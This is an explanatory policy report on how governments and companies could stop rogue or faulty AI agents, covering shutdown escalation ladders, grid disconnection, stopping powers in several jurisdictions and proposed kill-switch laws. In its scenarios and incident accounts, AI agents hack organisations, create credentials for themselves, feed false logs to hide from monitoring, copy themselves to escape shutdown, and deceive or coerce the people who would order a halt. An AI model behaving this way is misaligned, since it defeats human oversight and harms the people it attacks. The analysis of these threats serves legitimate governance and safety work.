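Ansari rates built-in off-switches as "requires R&D", meaning the idea is plausible but has no working prototype. He gives remote disablement the same technical rating but calls it politically speculative, because few countries would let a foreign power turn off their computers. He based his ratings on published documents, not tests. He also cites an estimate that on-chip controls would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. If chip makers had started in April 2026, when his paper appeared, the controls would come into wide use sometime between late 2031 and early 2034.

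### The Brown study's six rungs

Cutting the electricity needs no special chip, so people often think of it as the last resort. Colgan and colleagues asked whether US authorities could do it. They rank a power cut as the highest of six escalating responses to an AI system that has escaped control.

| Rung | Response | Who acts | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detection and monitoring | Developer, deployer | The system hides its activity, or nobody watches closely enough |
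| 2 | Voluntary network disconnection or revocation of credentials | Developer, cloud provider | The agent has access that no human knows about |
| 3 | Shutting down the model | Developer | Copies run on machines the developer doesn't control |
| 4 | Shutting down the facility | Data centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time |
| 5 | Compelled network disconnection | Internet carriers, exchanges, the data centre's landlord | One missed connection is enough, and the legal powers are unsuitable or untested |
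| 6 | Disconnection from the grid | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power takes over, or the agent uses computers outside US jurisdiction |

A power cut comes last because it is the costliest and least precise response. The study covers a moderately capable system running on hardware that someone can identify. It excludes a threat to civilisation, in which officials might ignore legal obstacles.

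In its scenario, a mid-sized firm licenses a leading developer's model and adapts it for commercial hacking work. The agent runs on rented equipment in a shared data centre. The developer's contract limits what the firm may build and sell but gives the developer no control over the finished agent or its servers, so rung 3 fails. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities. It creates more credentials for itself under the firm's verified billing relationship. Nobody has a complete list of these credentials, so rung 2 also fails. The agent then extracts payments disguised as consulting fees and adapts faster than the defenders can respond. It also feeds the firm false logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong.

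Safeguards short of a power cut can fail because the developer won't act, because it can't, because an attacker or the AI has compromised its systems, or because people can't agree in time that the system is out of control. Colgan and colleagues warn against treating these failures as independent. A capable system could cause all four by deceiving or coercing the people who would order the shutdown. The chance of all the safeguards failing together would then be much higher than the product of their separate failure rates.

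### Would cutting the power work?

The study concludes that "neither federal nor state officials could swiftly do so within the law". If private firms refuse to act, the realistic way to force a shutdown is through the courts, and cutting grid power is at best a weak fallback. Colgan and colleagues identify five reasons a shutdown order could fail, including difficulty locating the agent, backup power at the site, and legal and institutional uncertainty.

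Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) explains that US grid rules do not provide for urgently disconnecting an industrial site because of what its computers are doing to people far away. A court might eventually order the disconnection, but by then the agent could have copied itself elsewhere. The best-known emergency power in this area serves the opposite purpose. *The President and the Power Grid* (Klass and Owen, 2026) describes how the Energy Department used a law on temporary connections to keep an ageing coal plant running, which cost more than $100 million within months.

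Backup power is a more basic problem, because it would remain even if the law changed. Data centres have batteries and generators that take over when the grid fails, and this equipment works the same way after a deliberate disconnection. The study refers to two recent events in which backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. Two disturbances in northern Virginia fit that description:

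- In 2024, 60 data centres switched to backup power at the same moment, which removed 1,500 megawatts of demand from the grid. Inside Climate News' *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* reports that this could have caused a voltage spike, though grid operators brought the voltage back to normal.
- On 22 July 2026, a fault on a power line in Ashburn led operators to start their generators briefly, according to ServerNews' *Сбой в «Аллее дата-центров» привёл к мгновенному отключению 3 ГВт мощностей* (2026). Howland (2026), in *PJM eyes data center, crypto reliability requirements*, puts the lost demand at 3.8 gigawatts, the largest such event in the history of PJM, the regional grid operator.

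PJM responded by considering rules that would require data centres to stay connected through brief faults, because it is concerned about the stability of the grid. An order to disconnect several large sites at once could destabilise the grid in the same way for everyone else on it.

It is not unusual for a data centre to run without the grid. Earlier that month, the Energy Department told East Coast data centres to use their generators during a heatwave so that households would have more power for air conditioning (Hale, 2026, *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*). Some sites also generate much of their own electricity. At SpaceXAI's Colossus data centre, dozens of temporary gas turbines are powering an expansion (Gaffney, 2026, *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus*).

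If a site has backup generators, the authorities would have to cut the power and then wait for the fuel to run out or get somebody to turn the generators off. If they can get somebody into the building to do that, that person could shut down particular servers instead. A power cut is therefore useful mainly at sites with little backup power, which probably include many of the small sites where a model could run.

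The study covers only US authority over facilities that run leading US models. It leaves out international coordination, controls in the models themselves and general grid security. It also excludes deliberate misuse and ordinary system failure, because in those cases the authorities can order an owner to act. The connector emergency is therefore outside its scope, since all 10,000 deployers would want their agents to stop.

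A more important condition is that the agent can't quickly move to another computer. Colgan and colleagues acknowledge that some agents seem able to transfer to almost any device, and that a power cut is unlikely to stop them. Blycha and colleagues cite Anthropic research from October 2026 suggesting that models may be able to copy themselves without access to a data centre. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) separates incidents in which regaining control would be extremely costly from those in which it would be impossible. An agent that copies itself faster than officials can find it may cause the second kind, for which he recommends investing in resilience and limiting what an AI can attack.

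### Is computing power the best place to stop agents from many vendors?

Every agent needs a computer, no matter which vendor built the agent or what credentials it holds. Ansari adds that governments like to regulate computing power because they can detect large installations, deny people access to advanced chips, and measure how much computation someone uses. Three companies, TSMC, Samsung and Intel, make nearly all of the most advanced processors, so a rule that applied to a few factories would eventually reach most new AI chips. These are strong reasons to regulate computing power if the goal is to stop a large training run.

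Off-switches in chips are a much weaker control on running agents than on training models, partly because of the chips already in use. Petrie cites an estimate that the total computing power of NVIDIA chips doubles every ten months. If that continued and every new chip had an off-switch, chips without one would provide only a sixteenth of the total after 40 months. But if the old chips still worked, that sixteenth would equal all the NVIDIA computing power in the world on the day the rule began. Losing access to the rest would seriously hinder someone training a leading model, but would hardly affect someone who needed two chips to run an agent.

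The agent program itself doesn't need an AI chip. Withholding licences could cut it off from one model, but it might fall back to another on an older or foreign machine. A US authority can't count on foreign governments to honour its licence refusals. Ansari compares chip controls with the International Atomic Energy Agency, which works with the consent of member states and can't remotely disable a nuclear plant. Some designs would require several governments to agree before anyone disabled a chip, which might make the controls more acceptable but would probably slow them down.

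Shutting down the chips would also harm other customers. If the two US vendors in the connector emergency had two million business customers between them, a shutdown would interrupt more than 300 unaffected customers for each of the 6,000 affected companies, possibly including the people trying to fix the connector. The vendors could avoid this by suspending the 6,000 accounts, which requires no control over the chips.

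Cloud suspension may be more useful than chip controls here because it can stop an agent whose model runs abroad. If half of the 2,500 companies that use foreign models run their agent programs on US clouds, the cloud companies could stop 1,250 agents that neither US vendor can reach. Together, the cloud companies and the vendors could stop 7,250 of the 10,000 agents. The suppliers would first need to give the cloud companies a list of addresses, since billing records don't show which connector a program uses.

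## Who has the legal power to order a stop today?

In the connector emergency, the model vendors and cloud companies could stop 7,250 agents if they chose to, but very few AI laws would let a government make them do it. Perez searched for a power or duty to stop AI in forty instruments whose main purpose is to govern AI, including statutes, regulations, international codes, technical standards and companies' own safety policies. He left out laws on older activities that now involve AI, such as vehicle codes, and laws that only ban certain kinds of output.

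He counted a stop requirement as binding if it gives a public authority the power to order a halt, obliges a private party to carry one out, or makes developers build in the means of halting. Seven instruments qualified:

- the EU AI Act
- Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization
- Korea's newer Framework Act on AI
- Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence
- China's 2023 measures on generative AI services
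- China's 2026 measures on human-like AI services
- California's AI Transparency Act

Only the EU Act, Korea's older act and Vietnam's law provide a way to stop a system in operation. The other four instruments can be used to suspend a service, end a violation or revoke a licence. No instrument in force covers the servers, chips or power supply that agents run on, so none applies to cloud companies.

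The count depends partly on Perez's choices. Thirteen of the forty are American state laws on companion chatbots, none of which requires the operator to end a conversation. If he had treated them as one entry, the result would have been seven out of 28. He also excluded measures against a single user, because the system keeps running for everyone else. That makes sense for a dangerous model, but cutting off one account is often the best available way to stop a faulty agent. AI laws contain few stopping powers, but older laws fill some of the gaps, including vehicle codes, which Perez left out and which California has used to take driverless cars off the road.

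### The European Union

The AI Act's best-known stopping rule applies to high-risk systems, such as those used in employment, education and access to essential services. Article 14(4)(e) requires the provider, the firm that markets such a system, to include a "stop" button or similar procedure that halts the system "in a safe state". The person the deployer assigns to oversee the system can press the button, but no public authority can. The Act does not define a safe state.

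Article 26(5) requires the deployer to suspend its own use of a high-risk system if it has reason to think the system may be dangerous even when used as instructed. It must also inform the provider or distributor and the national authority. The deployer usually can't inspect the model, so it has few ways to discover such a danger on its own. Outsiders have even less influence. A bearing supplier that thought a customer's system was breaking the Act could complain to the national authority, which would only have to take the complaint into account.

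Under Article 79, national authorities can also require a firm to correct, withdraw or recall a risky system that breaks the rules. The firm has at most 15 working days to comply, in which time the bearings agent could place about 600,000 orders. If the firm does not act, the authority can itself restrict or recall the system. The Act defines a recall to include disabling a system already in use, so this power can apply to a running agent. Article 82 covers high-risk systems that follow the rules but are still dangerous. Article 83 covers formal failures such as missing technical documentation.

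Most of these rules have no practical effect yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending regulation, postponed the duties for high-risk systems, including the stop-button requirement and the deployer's duty to suspend. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in regulated products.

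The authorities' powers under Articles 82 and 83 took effect on 2 August 2026. But the Omnibus also postponed the rules that classify a system as high-risk, so these powers probably apply to few systems until December 2027. The authorities can still act against systems that break rules already in force, such as the Act's bans on certain practices.

Even after 2028, the law may never require the pump company's agent to have a stop button. Ordering bearings does not resemble any of the stand-alone uses that Cuatrecasas lists, which include biometrics and migration.

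One EU power does apply now to general-purpose models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission "may request" that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model where this is "necessary and appropriate". It can fine a provider that ignores the request up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. ComplexDiscovery, a legal news site, reported that the Omnibus left the AI Office, the Commission's AI unit, with its full enforcement role from 2 August 2026. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that the Omnibus expanded that role.

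The power also applies to foreign vendors. According to European Commission guidance, the rules cover any provider that places a model on the EU market, even one located outside the EU.

The European Commission can collect its own evidence before acting. Its *Article 91* lets it request documents from a provider, and its *Article 92* lets the AI Office test a model with help from independent experts. The Commission may also hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider first, which can end in binding commitments instead of a withdrawal. Providers also have procedural rights, under a recital that Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* reproduces. Article 93 sets no deadline for any of this, so nobody can say how quickly the Commission could act in an emergency.

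In the connector emergency, the Commission would struggle to justify using this power, because withdrawing models that aren't faulty would cut off every other customer in the EU. Withdrawal also wouldn't affect copies of an open-weight model that companies had already downloaded.

The Act can also move a duty away from the firm best able to carry it out. A company that puts its own name on another firm's high-risk system, or substantially modifies it, becomes the provider. The original firm must then give the new provider information and technical access, but Perez points out that the Act ties this help to certification, not to stopping the system.

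### Korea

Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization explicitly provides for an "emergency shutdown". Under Article 60(3), the head of any central government agency may ask a developer, user or provider of the technology to activate it when necessary to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. The recipient must comply unless it has good cause to refuse, but the article sets no deadline. The agency does not have to investigate first or show that anyone broke a rule.

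The power is weak because firms do not have to build a shutdown control. The Minister of Science and ICT may only recommend that they do, so an agency could ask a firm to activate a control that does not exist. Perez also doubts that the power would work in a real emergency, because every central agency holds it and no dedicated institution supports it.

The trigger would exclude the connector emergency, because unwanted bearings do not threaten anyone's life. It might cover the same fault in an agent that orders drugs for a hospital.

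It is unclear whether Article 60 binds a foreign vendor. The Act's table of contents lists no article on conduct abroad (Korea Legislation Research Institute, 2020), while the one for Korea's main law on information networks lists an article headed "Application to acts done overseas" (Korea Legislation Research Institute, 2024). This suggests that Korean lawmakers say so explicitly when they want a law to apply abroad, but article headings alone can't confirm that.

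The newer Framework Act on AI, in force since January 2026, adds a narrower power. If an investigation finds that an AI business has violated the Act, the Minister can order it to stop or correct the violation, and can fine it for disobeying. An official must first suspect a violation, so the power is of little use against a system that is causing harm while its operator follows the rules.

### Vietnam

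Perez thinks Vietnam's law assigns responsibility for stopping AI more completely than any other country's. According to the government's translation, VGP's *Viet Nam's Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Article 12 requires developers and providers to promptly fix, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident and to notify the authorities. Deployers and users must record and report the incident and help resolve it. State agencies can require a temporary suspension, a recall or a reassessment "when necessary".

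Vietnam's definition of a serious incident includes an event that causes or risks significant harm to property, so a flood of false orders could qualify. This makes Vietnam's trigger much broader than Korea's. A decree in force since May 2026 gives firms 72 hours to submit a preliminary report of an urgent incident and five working days for other serious incidents, according to Tilleke & Gibbins' *Vietnam Takes Major Step in AI Governance with New Guiding Decree* (2026). The bearings agent could place 86,400 orders in 72 hours, but the developer's duty to act "promptly" applies before the report is due.

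The law is also very new. Systems already running in March 2026 have until 1 March 2027 to comply, or 1 September 2027 in health, education and finance (Baker McKenzie, 2026). During that period, the authorities can request the suspension of an older system if they determine that it poses a risk of serious harm. They don't have to wait for an incident or rely on the firm's own assessment. As of early June 2026, the online portal for incident reports had not opened, and the government had announced no formal alternative.

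The law applies to foreign organisations that take part in AI activities in Vietnam. Foreign providers of high-risk systems must have a contact point in the country, and some must have a commercial presence or an authorised representative. But Tilleke & Gibbins find it unclear how the representation rule applies to services supplied from abroad. If a vendor has no staff or assets in Vietnam, officials may have the legal right to suspend its system but no practical way to enforce the order.

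### China

China's powers mainly target information. Under the 2023 measures on generative AI, a provider that discovers illegal content must promptly stop generating and transmitting it. Regulators ordinarily start with warnings, public criticism or an order to correct the problem within a set period. They can order the provider to suspend the service if it refuses to make corrections or if the circumstances are serious.

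The 2026 measures cover human-like interactive services and took effect on 15 July. They require a provider that discovers a major security threat to limit functions or stop the service, and to keep the relevant records. Perez found no other instrument that addresses what a firm must preserve when it stops a system. Regulators can order the service to stop if the provider refuses to make corrections, and can fine the provider up to 200,000 yuan if the violation harms people's lives or health.

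If a service from outside mainland China breaks the 2023 measures, the national internet regulator can have other authorities take "technical and other necessary measures" against it, which presumably include blocking it. A block would cut Chinese users off from the service but leave it running everywhere else.

Neither set of measures fits the purchasing agent well, because an order for 400 bearings is not illegal content and the agent is not a human-like companion.

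### What American AI law leaves out

The United States has no federal law on stopping AI. Executive Order 14,409, issued in early June 2026, directs officials to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to powerful models up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. It expressly does not require a licence or permit for new models. It gives tasks to five senior officials, including the Secretary of Homeland Security and the National Cyber Director, but it puts none of them in charge and gives none of them the power to order a company to halt a running system.

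California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, require large developers to report critical safety incidents. These include a model deceiving its developer to escape controls or monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Developers have 15 days to report in California and 72 hours in New York. They must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

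Neither law gives the recipient of a report the power to act on it. An official in California's Office of Emergency Services who learned that a model was evading its developer's controls could only ask the developer to stop the model.

Companies sometimes comply when the government asks. In June 2026, OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-5.6 at the administration's request, under protest. Perez attributes the government's influence to voluntary testing agreements. Such pressure is strongest on large American companies that want to stay on good terms with Washington, and much weaker on foreign vendors or people running open-weight models.

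### Older American powers that could be used

**Export controls.** The Commerce Department can restrict foreign access to American technology, as it did in June. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts decisions made under it from most of the ordinary rules on agency procedure and court review. If the department used this act in June, that exemption helps explain how it could act within hours and publish so little. But export controls give the department no general power to make an American company stop using its own software.

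The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 is more useful against foreign vendors. Once the President declares a national emergency over an unusual threat that comes largely from abroad, he or she can block transactions involving property in which a foreign country or citizen has an interest. An order might bar American companies from paying for or using a foreign vendor's model. The vendor would probably challenge the order under the Act's exemption for information and informational materials. In 2020, federal judges blocked restrictions on the video app TikTok partly because of that exemption.

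Neither power fits the simplest case in the connector emergency, where an American vendor serves an American company. Americans lost access in June only as a side effect.

**Court orders.** A judge can order almost any kind of halt, but somebody with a legal claim has to ask for it. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a mere possibility of irreparable harm is not enough for a preliminary injunction. The bearing supplier would need evidence that irreparable harm was likely, which might be hard to show if the pump company could pay for the bearings later. An injunction also generally binds only the parties and those acting with them, and suing ten thousand separate deployers would be very difficult.

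Courts have found ways around that problem for networks of infected computers, known as botnets. In 2011, the Justice Department obtained an emergency order against the unnamed operators of a botnet called Coreflood. The order let the government take over the botnet's command servers and tell infected machines in the United States to stop running the malware. The government did not have to sue the machines' many owners. This may be the closest precedent for stopping agents across many companies. It worked because the infected machines all took instructions from a few servers, but the 10,000 connectors have no such central server. Their shared update channel might serve the same purpose if they install updates automatically, because a court could order the connector's publisher to send out a clean version.

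Court orders are also more complicated when the vendor is foreign. In *Equustek*, Canada's Supreme Court upheld an order that required Google to remove search results worldwide. In *Google v. CNIL*, a privacy case, the EU's Court of Justice declined to require worldwide removal. A vendor could therefore face an order that courts in one country consider global and courts in another do not.

**Agency orders in particular industries.** The Federal Aviation Administration can order an emergency stop, a power that American AI law lacks. In March 2019, after two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, it grounded every 737 MAX in the United States "effective immediately", before anyone had established the cause. Aircraft already in the air could finish their flights, but the rest had to stay on the ground until they met set conditions for returning to service. Similar powers exist in other regulated fields, but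 they cover AI agents only when the agents work in those fields, and no agency has such a power over software that handles purchasing.

The Federal Trade Commission covers more industries but acts more slowly. It ordered the photo company Everalbum to delete, within 90 days, face-recognition models built from customers' photographs without proper consent. The commission relied on Everalbum's sworn statement that it had complied, because outsiders can't readily check that every copy of a model is gone.

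Courts can also undo a stop that is too broad. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the Interior Department suspended deepwater drilling for six months. A federal judge blocked the suspension because the department had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. The department withdrew its order and issued a new one with the same effect, and an appeals court later ruled that it was not in contempt for doing so. A government agency that halted every AI agent using a particular model could expect a similar challenge from customers whose agents were working properly.

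### What contracts allow

Private companies can often act faster than any of these authorities. The terms of service of model vendors and cloud companies usually allow them to suspend accounts that break their rules or create a security risk. In the connector emergency, most customers would have broken no rule, so a vendor would have to rely on the security clause. A customer that lost business could sue the vendor if the suspension went beyond what the contract allows. That risk could make a vendor hesitate to suspend 6,000 accounts based on a supplier's phone call, though most vendors write their own terms and give themselves broad discretion.

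This authority covers only the vendor's own customers. One US vendor can't suspend accounts at the other, and neither can order the pump company to shut down a program on the company's own server. A developer that releases an open-weight model has even less control. It may be able to withdraw a user's licence, but the model will keep running until the user deletes it or somebody enforces the withdrawal.

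California's AI Transparency Act requires one stop of this kind. A provider must revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours of discovering that the customer altered the system so that it can no longer label its output as AI-generated. The customer must then stop using the system, and the state's Attorney General can sue to enforce this. The law covers only missing labels, but the same approach could work for dangerous agents.

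A supplier may also want to refuse an agent's requests, and its right to do so is clearest when it has a contract with the customer. For a public website, American case law is less settled. In 2000, a court ordered a company to stop using software to collect eBay's listings after eBay's technical blocks had failed. Three years later, California's highest court refused to apply the same legal theory to unwanted emails that neither damaged nor impaired Intel's computers. LinkedIn fought for more than five years to keep out a company that copied its users' profiles, and won through its contract terms and a settlement. Perez expects disputes over blocking AI agents to start from these cases. Meanwhile, a supplier can still block an agent before any dispute about its right to do so is resolved.

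AI developers also make promises, mostly about what they will build or release. Perez found that the safety frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI provide for delaying development or withholding a model, but not for stopping one that customers are already using. In August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that its unreleased Astra model had reached the company's most serious level of hacking ability. It paused internal uses that did not meet stricter security controls and moved the model into isolated testing, but continued developing it.

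### Who may order what

The table includes public powers and the private right to cut off a customer. "Evidence" means what the party needs before it can act lawfully.

| Who | What they may order or do | Of whom | On what evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model | Model providers in the EU market, including foreign ones | A judgment that the measure is necessary and appropriate |
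| EU national authorities | Correct, withdraw or recall a system | The firm responsible for the system | Their own evaluation; little use for high-risk systems before December 2027 |
| EU deployers, from December 2027 at the earliest | Suspend their own use of a high-risk system | Themselves | Reason to think that the system may present a risk |
| Head of any central agency in Korea | Activate an emergency shutdown | Developers, providers and users; foreign reach unclear | Imminent harm to life or body |
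| Korean Minister of Science and ICT | Cease or correct a violation | AI businesses | An investigation that finds a violation |
| Vietnamese state agencies | Suspend, recall or reassess a system | Those responsible for systems in Vietnam, including foreign firms | A serious incident, or a finding of serious risk for older systems |
| Chinese regulators | Suspend a service, or have others act against a foreign one | Service providers | Refusal to correct a violation, or serious circumstances |
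| US Commerce Department | Restrict foreign access to a model | Holders of US technology | A national security judgment, which it may keep secret |
| US President | Block dealings with a foreign vendor | People and companies under US jurisdiction | A declared emergency over a threat from abroad |
| US courts | Stop specified conduct | The parties and those acting with them | A claimant's proof that irreparable harm is likely, among other tests |
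| Model vendors and cloud companies | Suspend an account | Their own customers | Whatever the contract requires, often the company's own judgment |

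## What new stopping powers have been proposed?

In late 2026, American officials had no direct legal power to order an AI company to halt a running system. A bill in Congress would give the Secretary of Homeland Security that power, and California's governor has recommended that the state have it too. Perez proposes a broader scheme that would also apply to the companies that supply the servers and chips. None of these proposals is law.

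### Who the AI Kill Switch Act covers

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917), a 2026 bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would add a section to the Homeland Security Act of 2002. Its sponsors are Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. The Secretary of Homeland Security would act through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect American computer networks.

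The bill applies to AI systems whose development took more than $100 million worth of computing power at American cloud prices. A company has duties under the bill only if it meets three conditions:

- It operates such a system, or a product that incorporates one.
- It offers the system to others through a programming interface, a hosted service or something similar.
- It and its affiliates earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year.

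The pump company would have no duties because it doesn't offer its agent to anyone else. A software vendor that sells agents built on another firm's model would have duties only if it earned $500 million from them. The revenue test also counts past revenue, so a new company could release a very powerful model and stay outside the bill until at least the following year.

The $100 million threshold is high. Training the 100-billion-parameter model in the earlier example would take about 2,000 H100 chips for three months, or 4.3 million chip-hours. At $3 per chip-hour, that would cost about $13 million, so a developer would have to use nearly eight times as much computing before the bill applied. If cloud prices halved, the developer could use twice that amount. The bill refers to the "prevailing" price without fixing a date, so a model might drop out of coverage as computing becomes cheaper.

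The Secretary would have to update both definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year after that. The bill lists factors to consider, including the burden on small businesses, the system's capabilities and how a developer releases its model files.

### Four controls, and an order to use them

The Secretary would also have 90 days to make these companies maintain four technical abilities:

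1. Stop the model from answering requests.
2. End users' access to it.
3. Suspend an account, a user or a "use pattern" that the company or the Secretary considers risky.
4. Shut the system down.

The third ability is the most useful against faulty agents, because a provider could cut off the pump company's agent without affecting anyone else. A "use pattern" could presumably mean every agent that uses the altered connector. The provider might recognise the connector from the list of tools each agent program sends to the model, but the altered version may look the same as the original.

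The Secretary would also have to consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing a model down, disabling one capability, or switching a service that depends on the model to a backup. CISA would publish voluntary standards for shutdowns within 180 days.

An order requires a "covered incident", which must have happened outside structured testing. The bill defines four kinds:

- Sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with one.
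- Unintended conduct by the system that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
- Concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- A loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Examples include changing its own safety restrictions and gaining unauthorised access to its own model files.

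The Secretary must determine that the incident "has occurred" before issuing an order, but only the second kind of incident requires actual harm. Officials could therefore act on a concealed capability or a sabotaged shutdown before anyone was hurt.

The Secretary could order any action proportionate to the incident, including the four above, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The company would have to preserve the model and its operating records, notify affected users where practicable, and confirm that it had carried out the order. CISA would then check that it had complied, for example through an audit or an inspection. The duty to preserve evidence would fill a gap in most existing law, since Perez found a comparable rule only in China's measures on human-like services.

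A company that disobeyed could be fined up to $20 million a day, after notice and an opportunity for a hearing. A company that only just met the revenue test would earn about $1.4 million a day from its AI, so the maximum daily fine would be nearly 15 times that amount.

The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. The Secretary would have five days to reply, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also petition the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., within 60 days of the order.

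The bill sets no expiry date for an order and no conditions for restarting the system. When the government forced Fable 5 offline in June, its users waited 19 days for it to return. Under the bill, a company would have a clear way to challenge an order in court, but if it lost, it would still depend on the Secretary to lift the order.

### Would the bill have helped in June or July?

The bill probably would not have covered the bypass that led to Fable 5's withdrawal, because the model had not resisted a shutdown, hidden anything or caused mass harm. The Commerce Department could still have used export controls, which the bill leaves in place.

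The attack on Hugging Face is a closer case. The bill's exclusion for testing might have applied, because the agents were taking part in a test of their hacking ability. The government could argue that the exclusion ended when they escaped onto the internet, since the bill defines red-teaming, or adversarial testing, as taking place in a controlled environment. OpenAI could reply that the exclusion also covers "other structured testing", which the bill does not define. Lieu's copy of the bill is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI publicly acknowledged its role in the attack. He and Moran introduced the bill on 23 July, and Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) connected the bill to the attack.

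The sponsors could remove this doubt by limiting the exclusion to effects that stay inside the test environment. An agent that breaks into another company's systems does the same damage whether or not its developer was testing it.

### The bill's prospects

The U.S. House of Representatives lists the bill as introduced, and the legislation tracker PolicyRisk shows no roll-call votes on it. By 5 October, at least 11 members had joined Lieu in supporting it, including Moran and another Republican, Anna Paulina Luna of Florida.

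Lieu said in August that Congress needed to pass the bill this year (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). If it has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

Members of Congress have also made three related proposals. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* describes an outline of the SAFE AI Act that Representatives Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy released on 19 November. The act would require leading AI developers to produce safety frameworks and incident reports, and would create an emergency power to stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger". An updated FRONTIER Act would create an Office of AI Security and penalise companies for near misses. These measures are mainly for finding problems, as is the AI Incident Reporting Act,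 which Moran introduced in late June, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026).

### S.B. 1047, the Californian forerunner

Two years earlier, California's legislature passed the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (S.B. 1047), which would have required a developer to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" before it began training a large model. H.R. 9917 imposes this duty much later, only after a company has earned substantial revenue.

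S.B. 1047 defined a full shutdown as ending the training of a large model and the operation of any copies or derivatives under the developer's control. A developer therefore didn't have to stop copies that other people had downloaded. The bill also required operators of computing clusters to be able to shut down the resources used by any customer who bought enough computing to train a large model. H.R. 9917 has no equivalent rule for firms that only rent out servers.

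But S.B. 1047 would not have given any official emergency power to order a shutdown. The state's Attorney General would have had to sue a company that broke the law and ask a judge for an order.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he argued that rules aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. In 2025, a group of experts he had convened published recommendations for AI safety rules. Their report kept the bill's whistleblower protections but did not mention a kill switch, according to TechRepublic's *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms,' Experts Say*.

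### California's recommendations of November 2026

Newsom returned to the idea in an executive order of 18 September 2026. He asked experts to consider a shutoff but did not require one, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026). The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026) named four of the experts: Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich. They advised the state's Government Operations Agency, which also consulted the Office of Emergency Services.

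California published recommendations on AI safety on 18 November. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) lists the main ones. Companies would have to develop independently verified procedures for containing and shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state would also set basic safety standards and could limit the use of AI to design its successors. This last power would affect the pace of development but would not stop an agent that is already running.

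The state's shutdown power would apply when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong, according to *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026), a CalMatters report republished by Lost Coast Outpost. H.R. 9917 has no such condition, so the Secretary could order a company to act even if it was already cooperating.

California's panel also wants companies to report critical safety incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days. H.R. 9917 would allow 15 days for a covered incident. The difference could have mattered in July. If the takeover that OpenAI discovered on 5 July had counted as a reportable incident, a 48-hour deadline would have fallen on 7 July, the day before the agents reached the public internet, and a 15-day deadline on 20 July, a week after the attack on Hugging Face ended.

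Independent verification may be hard to achieve. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies so they can keep working with them. The panel suggests that state officials could assign auditors to companies, and would let the state revoke the licence of an auditor that lost its independence.

Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with them to put "real shutdown authority into law".

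### Perez's alternative

Perez would require a working stop mechanism to be maintained at every site where someone can halt an agent. The proposal would also let the authorities issue time-limited emergency orders to infrastructure operators and have the parties agree on a joint interruption plan before deployment.

He would also give supervising authorities and independent evaluators an enforceable right to the evidence they need to decide on a stop. H.R. 9917 would let the Secretary demand documents and testimony, but it would give outside evaluators no access and victims no way to request an order. Hugging Face found the July attack before OpenAI did, so a scheme that relies mainly on developers' reports could miss the party that knows most.

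A second set of measures would apply when a stop fails. Perez considers such failures normal in complex, tightly connected systems and recommends backups that do not depend on AI. The pump company, for instance, might keep a simple stock spreadsheet and its supplier's phone number so it could buy bearings while its agent was down.

Perez gives an example of how people can fail to use a working stop button. In February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator at a railway station in Somerville, Massachusetts, and his clothing tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked stop button. An employee then stopped the escalator, but the man died ten days later. Everyone there was able and allowed to press the button, so a duty to install controls would not have helped.

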